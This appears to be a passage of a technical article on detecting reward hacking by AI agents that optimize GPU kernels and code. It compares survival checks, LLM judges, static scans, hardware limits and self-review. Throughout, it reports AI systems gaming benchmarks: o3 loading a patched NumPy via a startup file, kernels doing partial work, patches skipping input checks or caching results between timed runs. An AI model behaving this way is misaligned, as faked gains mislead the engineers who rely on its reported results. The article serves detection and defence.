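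The number of runs needed with each kernel to detect a saving *δ* is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*δ*)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a saving that is really there. For this kernel, *n* is about 565. Larger shares and speedups make the task much easier:

| Kernel's share of training time | Local speedup | Predicted training speedup | Chance of measuring 1.0× or less with three runs each | Runs needed with each kernel |
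|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2× | 1.0017× | 42% | 565 |
| 1% | 2× | 1.005× | 27% | 63 |
| 5% | 1.2× | 1.008× | 15% | 23 |
| 10% | 1.2× | 1.017× | 2% | 6 |

(These figures assume that the researchers already know how noisy the timings are. If they have to estimate the noise from a few runs, they need somewhat more.)

The 1% noise and the three runs in the example are assumptions. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much their training speeds varied or how often they timed each kernel. They ran three trials per task, but each trial was a separate search that ended with its own kernel, so the trials don't show how accurately any one kernel was timed.

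Repeating a measurement helps only if the repeats are independent. In an early version of Kennelly's test, a number-reading routine took 5.31 nanoseconds per number in one run and 4.37 in another, although each run averaged more than 130 million repetitions. Each run picked one random number and read it repeatedly, and the routine reads short numbers faster than long ones, so more repetitions within a run would not have narrowed the gap.

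Some errors also push every run in the same direction. In Arellano's *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, the test program times a reference kernel, then compiles the new kernel and times that. Compiling takes about 30 seconds, during which the operating system can move the program to another processor core, whose cache lacks the data the program needs to launch kernels. The new kernel took 23.64 microseconds without warm-up runs and 18.45 after ten of them, so the test had overstated its time by 28%. Averaging a thousand cold starts would not have removed this error. Keeping the program on one core while it compiled and adding more warm-up runs fixed it.

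Noise in the isolated score can also create a false gain. If a search times 100 equally fast versions with 1% noise and keeps the best score, that score will be about 2.5% too good on average. The chosen kernel can then pass the 1.02× threshold without being any faster. The check correctly finds no gain in training, but the agent got lucky and did nothing wrong.

### How much of the 73.8% could be noise?

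Noise alone can't explain most of the flags in the study by Zhao and colleagues. A kernel that really makes training faster, even slightly, has at least an even chance of measuring above 1.0×. So for every such kernel that the rule flags because of noise, at least one other should pass on average. Only 26.2% of the runs passed, so noise wrongly flagged at most about 26.2% of all runs. At least about 47.6% of all runs must therefore have crashed or slowed training for some other reason. If every honest gain had the 42% false alarm rate of the example, noise would account for up to 19 percentage points of the 73.8% of runs that were flagged.

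Even these limits are probably too high, because the runs that passed include any in which the agent found no isolated speedup. But the limits depend on how the researchers handled their timings. If they rounded training speedups to two decimal places before applying the rule, they flagged every gain below 0.5%. They may also have compared all 45 kernels for a task with the same baseline timing, in which case one unusually fast baseline run would make all 45 look slow.

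The results for the self-criticism variants suggest that shared errors of this kind are worth ruling out. When the search asked the agent to review its work after a random 10% of steps, the hacking rate was 81.6%. At 15% of steps it was 61.5%, and at 20% it was 79.9%. Each figure covers 387 runs if all of them finished, so differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent. An error shared by a whole batch of runs would produce the same pattern. There may instead be a real effect specific to 15%, though it's hard to think what would cause it.

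To show how many flags were false alarms, the researchers would need to publish each kernel's speedup in isolation and in training, the spread over repeated timings, a list of the kernels that crashed, and the share of training time that each original operation took. A useful control would be to install the original kernel as if it were new, since any flag it received would be a false alarm.

### How Meta measures tiny effects

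Companies with large data centers routinely measure effects far smaller than 1%. Meta has two systems for this, first described in *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) covers both at greater length and adds newer work on machine learning. The systems look for regressions, changes that make a service slower, but the statistics are the same for gains.

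Meta's main serverless platform runs on more than half a million machines and has about 800 regressions a year. The median regression increases processor use by 0.048%. About a tenth of the regressions add only 0.005% to 0.01%, but together these small ones would waste around 4,000 servers if nobody caught them.

ServiceLab tests changes before release. It records real requests and replays them to the old and new versions of a service. Each trial takes over an hour on average, so ServiceLab runs many at once on different machines. It can detect regressions as small as 0.01%. With 1% noise, that would take about 157,000 runs of each version, so Meta has to reduce the noise as well as repeat the test. (Halving the noise cuts the number of runs by a factor of four.)

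Much of the noise comes from differences between machines that are supposed to be identical. After millions of experiments, Wang and colleagues found that two machines gave results about as consistent as one machine if they had the same instance type, processor design, operating system version and data center region, and automatic clock boosting was turned off. The maker and speed of the memory chips mattered less.

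ServiceLab estimates the impact of each change to the platform from how much processor time the edited functions use in production, and skips testing changes whose estimated impact is below a threshold. Researchers running a survival check could likewise leave out kernels whose predicted saving is too small to measure.

FBDetect monitors services after release, when it can't repeat an experiment. It regularly samples which functions are running across Meta's servers and estimates each function's share of processor time. A 0.005% regression is almost invisible in a service's total, but if it comes from a function that uses 0.1% of the processor time, that function's own time rises by 5%. The same approach would help with the kernel in the noise example, because the speedup saves only 0.17% of the training time but 17% of the kernel's own time.

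Measuring functions separately produces its own false alarms. Wang and colleagues report that 34% of the function-level regressions were only "cost shifts", in which a programmer had moved code from one function to another without increasing total resource use. FBDetect therefore also checks the functions that call the suspect one, and reports nothing if their total resource use has barely changed.

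Temporary problems such as server failures and load spikes are a much larger source of false alarms. According to Wang and colleagues, typical methods for detecting a change in a series of measurements would have a false positive rate of 99.7% at Meta. FBDetect checks whether a change goes away by itself. To find the smallest regressions on the serverless platform, it compares several hours of new data with the previous ten days. A separate setting catches regressions of 3% sooner.

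Even Meta usually has too few GPUs to repeat machine learning training tests. Since mid-2024, it has instead run training benchmarks continuously and used FBDetect to look for changes in the results. When FBDetect finds a change, ServiceLab repeatedly tests the suspected edits to find the cause. The combined system spends most of its GPU time where there is already some evidence of a problem.

FBDetect now finds thousands of regressions a week, according to sysdesign-wiki's *FBDetect*, a summary of an April 2026 Meta engineering post. An AI system has begun helping engineers fix them.

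### When the new code doesn't fit the workload

More accurate timing won't help if the new code can't run in the full program, as happened with many of the agents' kernels in the *FastKernels* tests. A kernel can also depend on how its data is arranged in memory. If it needs each row of a table stored in one piece but the real model stores each column that way, the program has to rearrange the data before every call, and the copying can take up all the time the kernel saves.

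Training also requires a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter after the model makes a prediction in the forward pass. PyTorch derives the backward pass automatically for its own operations but not for a custom kernel. An agent that writes only a fast and correct forward pass may have met every requirement of its test, but the kernel would still fail in training. Zhao and colleagues list disabling gradients as an exploit, which is fair if the agent knew that the kernel was for training. They don't report whether the agents were told this. If the instructions never mentioned training, a missing backward pass results from a gap in the specification.

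A gain can also disappear when another part of the hardware limits speed, as memory did for Gallego's kernel. Similarly, a faster kernel won't speed up a training run if the GPU already spends its time waiting for the CPU to prepare the next batch of data. Causal profiling could identify such cases before anyone installs a new kernel.

Finally, the workload may hardly use the component. ServiceLab normally blocks requests that would write to production databases, so some code never runs during a test, and a real speedup in that code would appear to have no effect. For code that does run, ServiceLab makes the effect easier to detect by identifying which parts of the platform a change affects and replaying traffic for those parts. Engineers then have to scale the result back down to know how much the change affects the whole service.

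### How many flags are hacks?

If most gains are honest, even a moderate false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that 15 of 100 local gains are hacks, and that a check flags 90% of hacks and 30% of honest gains. It will flag 13.5 hacks and 25.5 honest gains on average. Only 35% of its flags are hacks:

(0.15 × 0.90) / (0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.30) = 0.35

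If half the gains were hacks, 75% of the same check's flags would be correct. Researchers who test a detector on such a balanced set can therefore get a much better result than engineers will see in practice. Wang and colleagues warn that too many false alarms lead engineers to ignore even correct warnings.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by comparing the measured saving with the predicted one and accounting for uncertainty. For example, they could flag a gain only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the measured saving lies below half the predicted saving. The kernel with a 10% share and a 2× speedup has a predicted saving of 5%. With the same 1% noise and three runs each, a measured saving of 4.5% has an interval from 2.9% to 6.1%, which is entirely above half the predicted saving (2.5%), so the gain has survived.

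For the kernel with a 1% share, the measured saving might be −0.3%, with an interval from −1.9% to 1.3%. A rule with a threshold of 1.0× would flag it, but the test is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and the predicted saving of 0.17%.

The next step would be to time that kernel in place. Even if its own running time varied by 5% between runs, three runs with each version would almost always show that a 1.2× speedup was still there. Engineers would still need to time the whole program to look for side effects.

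If these changes reduced the false alarm rate in the illustration from 30% to 10% and the check still flagged 90% of hacks, it would flag 8.5 honest gains instead of 25.5, and 61% of the gains it flagged would be hacks.

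## When does a reward hack pass the check?

A reward hack passes a survival check when it makes the full workload faster but causes errors or losses that the workload doesn't measure. The code may round numbers too coarsely, skip part of the calculation, drop a feature, or fail on inputs that rarely occur. The time saved is real, so timing the whole program can't distinguish the hack from a legitimate gain.

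Amdahl's law doesn't help detect a hack that skips work, because it deals only with time. Suppose a component takes 10% of the running time, and a hack halves that by doing half the work. The program runs 1.053 times as fast, just as it would after a legitimate 2× speedup of the component, and the survival ratio is 1 in both cases. The check can catch a hack that only hides work from a timer, because that work still adds to the running time of the full program.

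### Skipped work

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports a reward hack among its own results. The KernelBench task was to apply softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, which should turn each row into probabilities that add up to 1. The kernel instead applied softmax separately to each chunk of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384. It scored 1.741×, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days.

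The error passed the benchmark's test because the test allowed each number to be off by 0.01. The correct probabilities averaged about 0.0000025. The kernel's were about 384 times as large, but still only about 0.001. An output of all zeros would also have passed on this task and three of the other 59 the researchers used. Another kernel scored 283× after writing only 0.3% of its output.

Nobody reports installing the softmax kernel in a full model. If someone did, the speedup would probably survive because the kernel does less work, but the model would calculate wrong probabilities.

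The training experiment by Zhao and colleagues could have missed hacks like this because its hidden score was training throughput, the amount of training done per second. Two of the exploits they list could raise that score, although they don't report a case where either did. One is disabling gradients. PyTorch stops with an error if no gradients reach any of the model's parameters, but training can continue if only some layers lose their gradients. The run then gets faster while those layers stop learning.

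The other exploit is changing a precision setting for the whole program. This can speed up operations that the agent never rewrote, so training may save more time than the kernel's share of training time allows. A survival ratio well above 1 would be a warning sign, but a rule that only checks whether training got faster would pass the kernel. The 73.8% hacking rate therefore excludes any hacks that sped up training.

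### Rare inputs and missing features

Some hacks give correct results nearly all the time. Shetty and Jain describe several from the GSO benchmark in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up Hugging Face Datasets, a library for handling training data. The library can select rows about 100 times as fast if their numbers form an unbroken sequence. A human expert's version checks every number, but Claude's checks only the first, middle and last. If a user asks for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, those three numbers fit an unbroken sequence, so the library returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead.

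The benchmark tested unbroken ranges, reversed ranges and random selections, and none of these tests exposed the fault. A training run that reads its data in order would get both the speedup and the correct rows. Someone who swapped a single row in a long list could get the wrong data without an error message.

In another task, a Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a library that checks the format of data, by deleting the code that registers newly created classes. Programs could then no longer save certain objects with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing them. A web service that never saves such objects would simply run faster. Even after applying GSO's speed requirement, Shetty and Jain found that 1% to 5% of models' attempts were hacks.

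Serious failures can be hard to notice when they are rare. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited 2,638 machine-written kernels that another project's tests had accepted as correct, and found that 39.5% failed at least one check that allows no margin of error. Usually the kernel had replaced an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation) with an ordinary number. Training programs look for these values to detect that a run has gone wrong, so such a kernel can hide the failure. Testing the kernel on a workload that produces no infinities or NaNs won't reveal the problem.

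The 39.5% falls to 8.7% without that one check. The models may never have been trying to preserve NaNs. Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel was supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a PyTorch module, so it should treat invalid values the same way.

### The L2/079 kernel

Qu and colleagues had to choose between speed and safety for a kernel on SOL-ExecBench problem L2/079. The kernel was correct on every input shape they tried. It overflowed only on stress inputs, which contain extreme or unusually structured values, because its 16-bit format can't represent anything above 65,504.

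The accepted kernel was less than a third as fast as the fragile one it was chosen over (about 0.48× against 1.62×). A search loop that scored only throughput would have kept the fragile kernel, and a full workload with moderate values would have confirmed its speedup.

Qu and colleagues don't say whether any real model produces values large enough to cause the overflow. If a model never does, the faster kernel is a legitimate gain for that model. The danger is that someone will reuse the kernel elsewhere because it passed a check that never tested large values.

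### Claude's C compiler

The same thing can happen with correctness tests, as it did with the C compiler that Claude built under human supervision. The 186,000-line compiler passes the entire GCC torture suite, the more than 900 C programs that its developers used to test it. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests but 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones.

Nearly all the hidden failures occurred because Claude's compiler accepted invalid C programs that it should have rejected, such as ones that pass three arguments to a function that takes two, or use `break` outside a loop. The torture suite had never tested this because it checks only that valid programs produce the right output.

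The published figures imply that nearly all of the compiler's hidden-test failures came from invalid programs. A score of 83.3% means about 50 failures. Of the hidden tests, 88 are valid programs that combine several features, and the compiler passed over 97% of them, so it failed at most two. Another 150 tests come from the torture suite, which it had already passed. That leaves about 48 failures among the 61 tests with invalid programs. Without those 61 tests, its hidden score would have been about 99%, higher than its visible score.

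A survival check on a compiler would normally compile real software. Almost all of that code is valid, because its developers have already compiled it with another compiler, so the check would show nothing wrong with a compiler that fails to reject invalid code. Programmers would discover the fault only when they made a mistake and got a finished program instead of an error message.

Zhao and colleagues count this gap as reward hacking regardless of intent, and nothing in their account suggests that Claude or its supervisors were avoiding the work. They also warn that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct, because the hidden tests can't cover every use either.

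### Workloads that resemble the test too closely

A full workload can share the weaknesses of the original test. Four of Gallego's kernels passed the held-out test because the task descriptions had revealed its settings. A full program that uses the benchmark's input sizes gives the optimizer the same advantage. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) optimized a normalization kernel for one input shape and found that it performed worse on others (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). A model that uses the original shape would show the full gain, but that result would be weak evidence of a similar gain in any other model.

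The flaw can also be in the task. Lange and colleagues show a KernelBench kernel that ran 123.6 times as fast as PyTorch. The task runs a convolution, averages the result over its channels and applies softmax to the average. Softmax of a single number is always 1, so the final output is the same constant for every input, and the kernel writes that constant. A larger program built around this task would get the full speedup and the correct output, so the check would pass the kernel even though no useful model ignores its input this way.

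When Lange and colleagues excluded every task they considered compromised, their system's average speedup fell from 3.13× to 1.49×. Hacking doesn't account for all of that drop. They excluded most of these tasks because a language model had judged the PyTorch code inefficient, and a kernel that fixes inefficient code is a real improvement. One of their examples, a 51× speedup, came from multiplying by a diagonal matrix without first filling in its zeros. That gain should survive in any program that contains the same wasteful code.

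A hack can also reach the full workload through the software environment. In a GSO task, OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a NumPy function. It added a file that Python runs automatically at startup, which made the benchmark load a different, preinstalled copy of NumPy with o3's own function patched in. GSO doesn't include a full workload, so this is hypothetical, but if engineers ran one in the same environment, the startup file could take effect there too, and they would again time the wrong library. They could avoid this by starting from a clean environment and installing only the intended change.

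### A hack hidden behind an honest gain

An end-to-end measurement gives one result for the whole patch, so a large legitimate gain can hide a small hack. The self-timing that Qu and colleagues banned is a mild example. For about the first third of one search, the kernels that led to its best result relied on self-timing, and removing it reduced the speedup from 25.36× to 23.88×.

If the banned part had contributed nothing in a full program, the kernel would have saved 95.81% of its old running time there instead of the predicted 96.06%, a survival ratio of 0.997. No realistic threshold would flag such a small drop, and a harmful shortcut of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

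Engineers can look for reward hacks by removing parts of a patch one at a time and repeating the measurements. This is slow for a large patch, and it can mislead when two edits help only together.

### What a pass shows

A pass shows that the new code saved time in one program, on the hardware and inputs the engineers used. If they measured only throughput, the pass doesn't show whether the output is still good enough.

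In the invented example from the discussion of false alarms, 15 of 100 local gains were hacks, and the check flagged 90% of the hacks and 30% of the honest gains. Only 2.5% of the gains that passed were hacks. But this assumes that the check catches 90% of hacks overall. Among the submissions that Lin and colleagues flagged, 44% had lowered the numerical precision, which usually brings real speed. If the same share of hacks in the example did this, and a throughput check missed all of them but still caught 90% of the rest, 11% of the gains that passed would be hacks. That compares with 15% before the check, so passing would do little to rule out a hack.

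### Measuring quality as well as speed

For training, engineers can measure the time needed to reach a given loss. This is the amount of data the model needs, divided by the amount it processes per second. If a less precise kernel raises throughput by 5% but the model then needs 8% more data, training takes about 3% longer. The nanochat speedruns already time how long it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability.

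Loss is an average over a great deal of data, however, so a fault that affects one input in a million will barely change it. Engineers also need to compare the kernel's output with a reliable reference. Agarwal and colleagues measure the error relative to the size of the correct output:

relative error = ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖

Here *y* is the correct output, *ŷ* is the kernel's, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They accept errors below 2%. An output of all zeros has an error of 100%, however small the correct values are. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote, and whether the output has required properties, such as softmax rows that add up to 1. Any one of these checks would have caught both the 1.741× and 283× kernels.

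Choosing how much error to allow is difficult because a correct kernel makes larger rounding errors on some inputs than on others. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, found that correct versions of one normalization kernel needed a tolerance 20 times as large on rows of nearly zero values as on ordinary random inputs. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of correct runs of kernels from one popular library. Developers often respond by loosening their tests. Shi estimates from the histories of 11 kernel libraries that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

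Loose tests let real faults through. In vLLM, an engine for serving language models, a kernel read from the wrong place in memory under certain conditions and corrupted its output. Its test allowed errors of up to 0.5 in most settings and examined only a small part of the output. Shi's alternative calculates a separate error limit for each number in the output, based on the inputs and on where the kernel is supposed to round. It caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and raised no false alarms in the main tests of correct kernels.

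Running a kernel several times on the same input can expose faults that an accuracy test misses. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes an agent's kernel that seemed to run 104 times as fast as PyTorch. It used slightly more of the GPU's fast shared memory than the chip allows, and returned garbage. The garbage passed the accuracy test because the correct values were smaller than the permitted error. The output also changed from run to run, so Wafer added a check that repeated outputs match exactly. A kernel that gives the same wrong answer every time would still pass that check.

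Stress inputs are the best protection against problems like the L2/079 overflow, but running them on every candidate takes a lot of GPU time. Qu and colleagues automatically tested each new best kernel on unfamiliar shapes and extreme values. Before submitting a kernel, they repeated the tests with 16 random seeds. After adopting this approach, they tested 2.6% of all candidates but 94.9% of the new bests, and 1.8% of the new bests they tested failed.

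The checking software can have bugs too. For a time, Qu and colleagues' scorer marked kernels correct even when it had run only some of the required tests. They later demoted the affected kernels, and some of their best results got worse.

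## How does the check compare with other detectors?

A survival check measures how a change affects a program, while most other detectors analyze the code or how the benchmark timed it. The check is better at finding gains that disappear in the full system. Detectors that analyze the code need fewer resources and are better at showing whether an agent cheated, but they miss slowdowns that depend on the hardware. No published study seems to have run all of these detectors on the same kernels, so this comparison relies on separate experiments with different tasks.

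### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that reads an agent's code and decides whether the code is a hack. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared LLM judges with held-out tests on 154 hard problems from programming contests. Agents could cheat easily because they could read and edit both the test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

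On problems with clear rules, GPT-5 missed no known hacks as a judge and raised one false alarm. Held-out tests produced more errors. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, three used shortcuts that worked on many inputs but not all, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's shortcut programs passed every held-out test. Gabor and colleagues concluded that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests add little.

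The judge's perfect record on problems with clear rules is based on only four hacks, as the rates in the paper imply. A judge that missed half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also reviewed only a sample of the programs that no detector had flagged, so they may have overlooked some hacks.

Gabor and colleagues think contest problems are easier to judge than large codebases. They cite METR's results on more complex tasks, where a judge missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest solutions.

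Shetty and Jain built their HackDetector for larger codebases. It gives GPT-5 the model's patch, a human expert's patch, the relevant tests and a short rubric on what counts as gaming the benchmark. It then asks for several independent verdicts and takes the majority. They tuned it by checking hundreds of flagged hacks by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not missed hacks, and they don't report how often either occurs.

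Judges did much worse on TRACE, a benchmark from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). TRACE contains 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest, and covers 54 kinds of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it compared sessions in groups and 45% when it judged them one at a time.

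The 63% is a macro F1 score by the paper's own definition, although the paper's introduction describes it as the share of hacks detected. An F1 score combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of hacks caught). Macro F1 averages the score for hacks with the equivalent score for honest sessions. If half the sessions were hacks, random guessing would score about 50%. With the same split, a judge that never raised a false alarm would score about 45% if it caught one hack in nine, and about 63% if it caught one in three. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it saw sessions one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks.

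The judges were better at recognizing mechanical hacks, such as edited tests, than hacks that depended on context. They often judged a hack acceptable because the user in the session had accepted it or the agent had disclosed it. Running a judge several times doesn't fix these errors, since repeated runs of the same model agreed about 90% of the time.

Judges also use rating scales differently. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has each judge score solutions from 0 to 10, then sets a separate threshold for each judge and type of task, aiming to flag only 5% of honest solutions.

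All the judges in *EvilGenie* and TRACE date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

### What the code doesn't show

*EvilGenie* suggests that judges are better than held-out tests, but Gallego's experiments suggest the opposite. The two studies covered different problems. A judge can see when a program has stored the answers to known test cases, because the answers are in the code or the code reads them from a file. The problem with Opus's kernel for carry-less multiplication is harder to see. The kernel slowed down on longer numbers because its lookup tables no longer fit in the registers. A judge would need to know in detail how the compiler and the chip work to predict this from the code, but running the kernel on the longer numbers reveals the slowdown in seconds.

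The held-out tests also measured different things. Those in *EvilGenie* mainly checked whether the answers were right. Gallego's also measured speed, and most of the failures he found gave correct output.

A judge can still help to explain why a gain vanished. In the earlier invented example with 100 local gains, a survival check flagged 13.5 hacks and 25.5 honest gains on average. Suppose a judge with METR's error rates then read the flagged code. It would confirm about 11.2 of the hacks and 1.2 of the honest gains, so 91% of the remaining flags would be hacks instead of 35%. The two detectors together would catch 75% of all hacks, compared with 90% for the survival check alone. (This assumes that METR's error rates apply to kernels and that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the check's.)

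LLM judges may find few hacks once the tests are strict. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 examine the 453 KernelBench kernels that still beat PyTorch after the hidden tests and the fairer baseline. Only four were genuine hacks, and all four disappeared when the researchers removed the test inputs and dimensions from the models' instructions. GPT-5.5 had also written some of the study's kernels, so it wasn't a fully independent judge.

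### Scans and proofs

A static scan searches code for forbidden patterns without running it, which takes almost no compute. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) lets an agent change only one file, and a scan rejects edits to any other file before they use GPU time. The scan in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) rejects code that contains no CUDA kernel or leaves all the work to a library. The first of three layers of checks in *KernelGenBench* (2026) blocks calls to ready-made operations. Together, the three layers stopped 13 submissions when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five.

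These rules work well against the hacks that Tehrani and colleagues listed, such as calling the reference code or defining a kernel and never using it. The rules don't work when the important code isn't readable. For example, Lin and colleagues found submissions that hid compiled machine code inside text strings and loaded it when the program ran.

Scanning for suspicious branches is harder. A rule against special cases for particular input values would catch the fast path for *d* = 2 in Opus's sumcheck kernel. A similar rule for input sizes would flag size-specific tuning, which Zhang and colleagues consider normal GPU programming. Neither rule would catch the carry-less multiplication kernel, because it has neither kind of branch.

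A mathematical proof can cover untested inputs. *LARK* (2026) describes a system in which agents write proofs that a kernel is correct, and Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies them. The task fixes the theorem before anyone sees the kernel, so an agent's mistake can make a proof fail but can't cause Lean to certify the wrong claim. A proof that the output is correct doesn't show that the kernel will be fast at an untested size.

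### Fixing the measurement

Changing how a benchmark measures time can prevent hacks that would otherwise need a detector. In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent in a search loop on 100 tasks from the SWE-fficiency benchmark. The test script ran each workload many times and averaged the timings, so an agent could store the answer from the first run and reuse it.

The researchers' detector combined Shetty and Jain's judge with SWE-fficiency's check, which looks for code that behaves differently when a timing loop calls it. That older check had missed stored results when used alone. The researchers reviewed every flag by hand.

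The agent matched or nearly matched the human expert's speedup on 62% of tasks, but 18 of those patches were hacks, so the share of tasks with an honest success was 44%. Fourteen of the 18 stored results or kept some other state between runs. When Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment and timed only the first run, the number of hacks fell to three and the share of honest successes was 46%.

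Some of the flags are debatable. One patch to a plotting library postponed a rotation until other code needed the result. The timed workload never used the result, so the patch looked very fast. Programmers often postpone work like this, and the patch could save time in any program that discards some of its rotations. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may flag legitimate fast paths and miss subtle exploits.

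Lin and colleagues protect the timer while a kernel runs. Their test program counts active threads, checks that the kernel hasn't replaced the timing functions, and gives each run fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses. A full workload would expose many of the same hacks, but these checks take much less setup. The test program also bans multiple GPU streams, which excludes some legitimate optimizations.

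Repeating the measurement can remove false gains caused by noise. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-evaluation that timed each program in four benchmarks 30 times. Only 6.11% of the implementations previously labeled as fast were significantly faster than the reference versions. The paper's own benchmark credits a speedup only if it passes a statistical test.

### Hardware limits

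A GPU can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data. A kernel that has to do a given amount of work therefore can't finish sooner than

minimum time = max(calculations / peak calculation rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100. The calculations take at least 0.138 milliseconds and moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, so any measured time below 0.138 must be wrong. Real kernels rarely reach this limit, and the lab advises a closer look at any that come very near it.

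Lin and colleagues calculate such a limit for every problem in their benchmark. If a kernel beats the limit, they inspect both instead of automatically rejecting the kernel. Their formula uses the size of the data but not its values, so a legitimate kernel could beat the limit by exploiting repeated numbers or a matrix that is mostly zeros.

This test catches only extreme hacks. Lin and colleagues point out that a kernel can be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times the minimum possible time. A hack could make such a kernel appear five times as fast as it really is, and its measured time would still be above the minimum. The faulty softmax kernel that scored 1.741× would probably also pass, because it still read and wrote all the data.

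A simple cap on believable speedups works similarly. *AutoTuneBench* sends any speedup above 10× to a person for review. This caught two kernels with apparent speedups of 61,000× that returned their input unchanged, as GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel did.

Hardware limits can also identify kernels that are much too slow. In *Correct but Slow*, Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) describe a kernel that passed KernelBench's correctness test but ran more than 300 times slower than PyTorch. They compared 22 kernels with the hardware limit and a standard library, and the two comparisons together flagged every inefficient kernel. These comparisons can warn engineers that a large speedup came from a poor starting version, but they don't detect cheating.

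### Asking the agent to check itself

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent could notice its own reward hacking. At certain points in the search, the agent reviewed its past edits and scores to judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that it was, later prompts included a warning, but the score used to choose which version to keep did not change.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
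|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Having the model review each new best score gave the lowest hacking rate on kernels and the highest on ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench figures cover only ten problems, so the increase may not be reliable, but the results give little reason to depend on self-criticism. The model couldn't see the hidden score, so it had to guess which gains were real. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often its warnings were correct, which would be needed to compare it with other detectors.

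### Combining the detectors

The table shows which hacks each detector is likely to catch, judging from these experiments and from how the detectors work.

| Detector | Wrong measurement | Skipped work | Code that fits only the tested inputs | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static scan | Obvious tampering | Unused kernels and banned library calls | Obvious special cases | Rarely |
| Protected timer and fresh inputs | Usually | Stored results | Rarely | Rarely |
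| Hardware limit | Impossible speeds | Impossible speeds | Impossible speeds | Rarely |
| LLM judge | If visible in the code | If visible in the code | Special cases, but few hardware effects | Sometimes |
| Held-out inputs | Rarely | If the output is wrong | Usually, if the inputs differ enough | If errors appear on the new inputs |
| Full workload, speed only | Usually | Only if no time is saved | If the gain disappears on its inputs | Rarely |
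| Full workload, speed and output quality | Usually | If the output gets noticeably worse | If its inputs expose the problem | If it measures the cost |

Using more detectors catches more hacks but also raises more false alarms. If five detectors each flag 5% of honest gains, and their errors are independent, 23% of honest gains will get at least one flag. A flag from a single detector should therefore usually lead to a closer look instead of automatic rejection.

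KernelGuard, the system that Baslak and colleagues built for kernel competitions, combines static rules, hardware limits and an LLM judge. When the judge is confident that it has found a new hack, the system turns the finding into a cheap rule for later submissions. The recorded hacking rate fell after they installed it, but nobody has tested whether one order of detectors works better than another. The costs and errors in these studies support roughly this order:

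1. Protect the timer, use fresh inputs and repeat the timing. In *PerfAgent*, a change to the timer alone prevented most hacks.
2. Scan the code and compare its speed with the hardware limit. Neither takes any extra GPU time.
3. Test each new best version on held-out sizes and extreme values, which often takes only seconds.
4. Have an LLM judge read every version that engineers intend to keep. Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests as a filter to save on judging, but some of the shortcuts in their own study passed those tests.
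5. Run the full workload when the predicted saving is large enough to measure, and check the output as well as the speed. *RealisticTritonBench* measures how long a model takes to produce its first word and each later one, along with the model's accuracy.
6. Have a person examine the cases where the detectors disagree, and any unusually large gain that passed them all.

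## Does the check still work when agents are optimized against it?

A survival check is most trustworthy when the agent can't learn from its results. If engineers keep the check hidden, it can expose gains that aren't real, but it doesn't help the agent find better ones. If they use the results to decide which code to keep, the check becomes a new proxy, and the search tends to produce code that does well on the check's particular workload or inputs.

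Optimizing agents against a check is less risky when the check measures the goal itself. An engineer who only wants one program to run faster on one stable workload can use its speed as the score, as Shew did with Turborepo, as long as something else protects the quality of the output. The risk is greater when a few workloads stand in for many others.

### How far to trust a reused test

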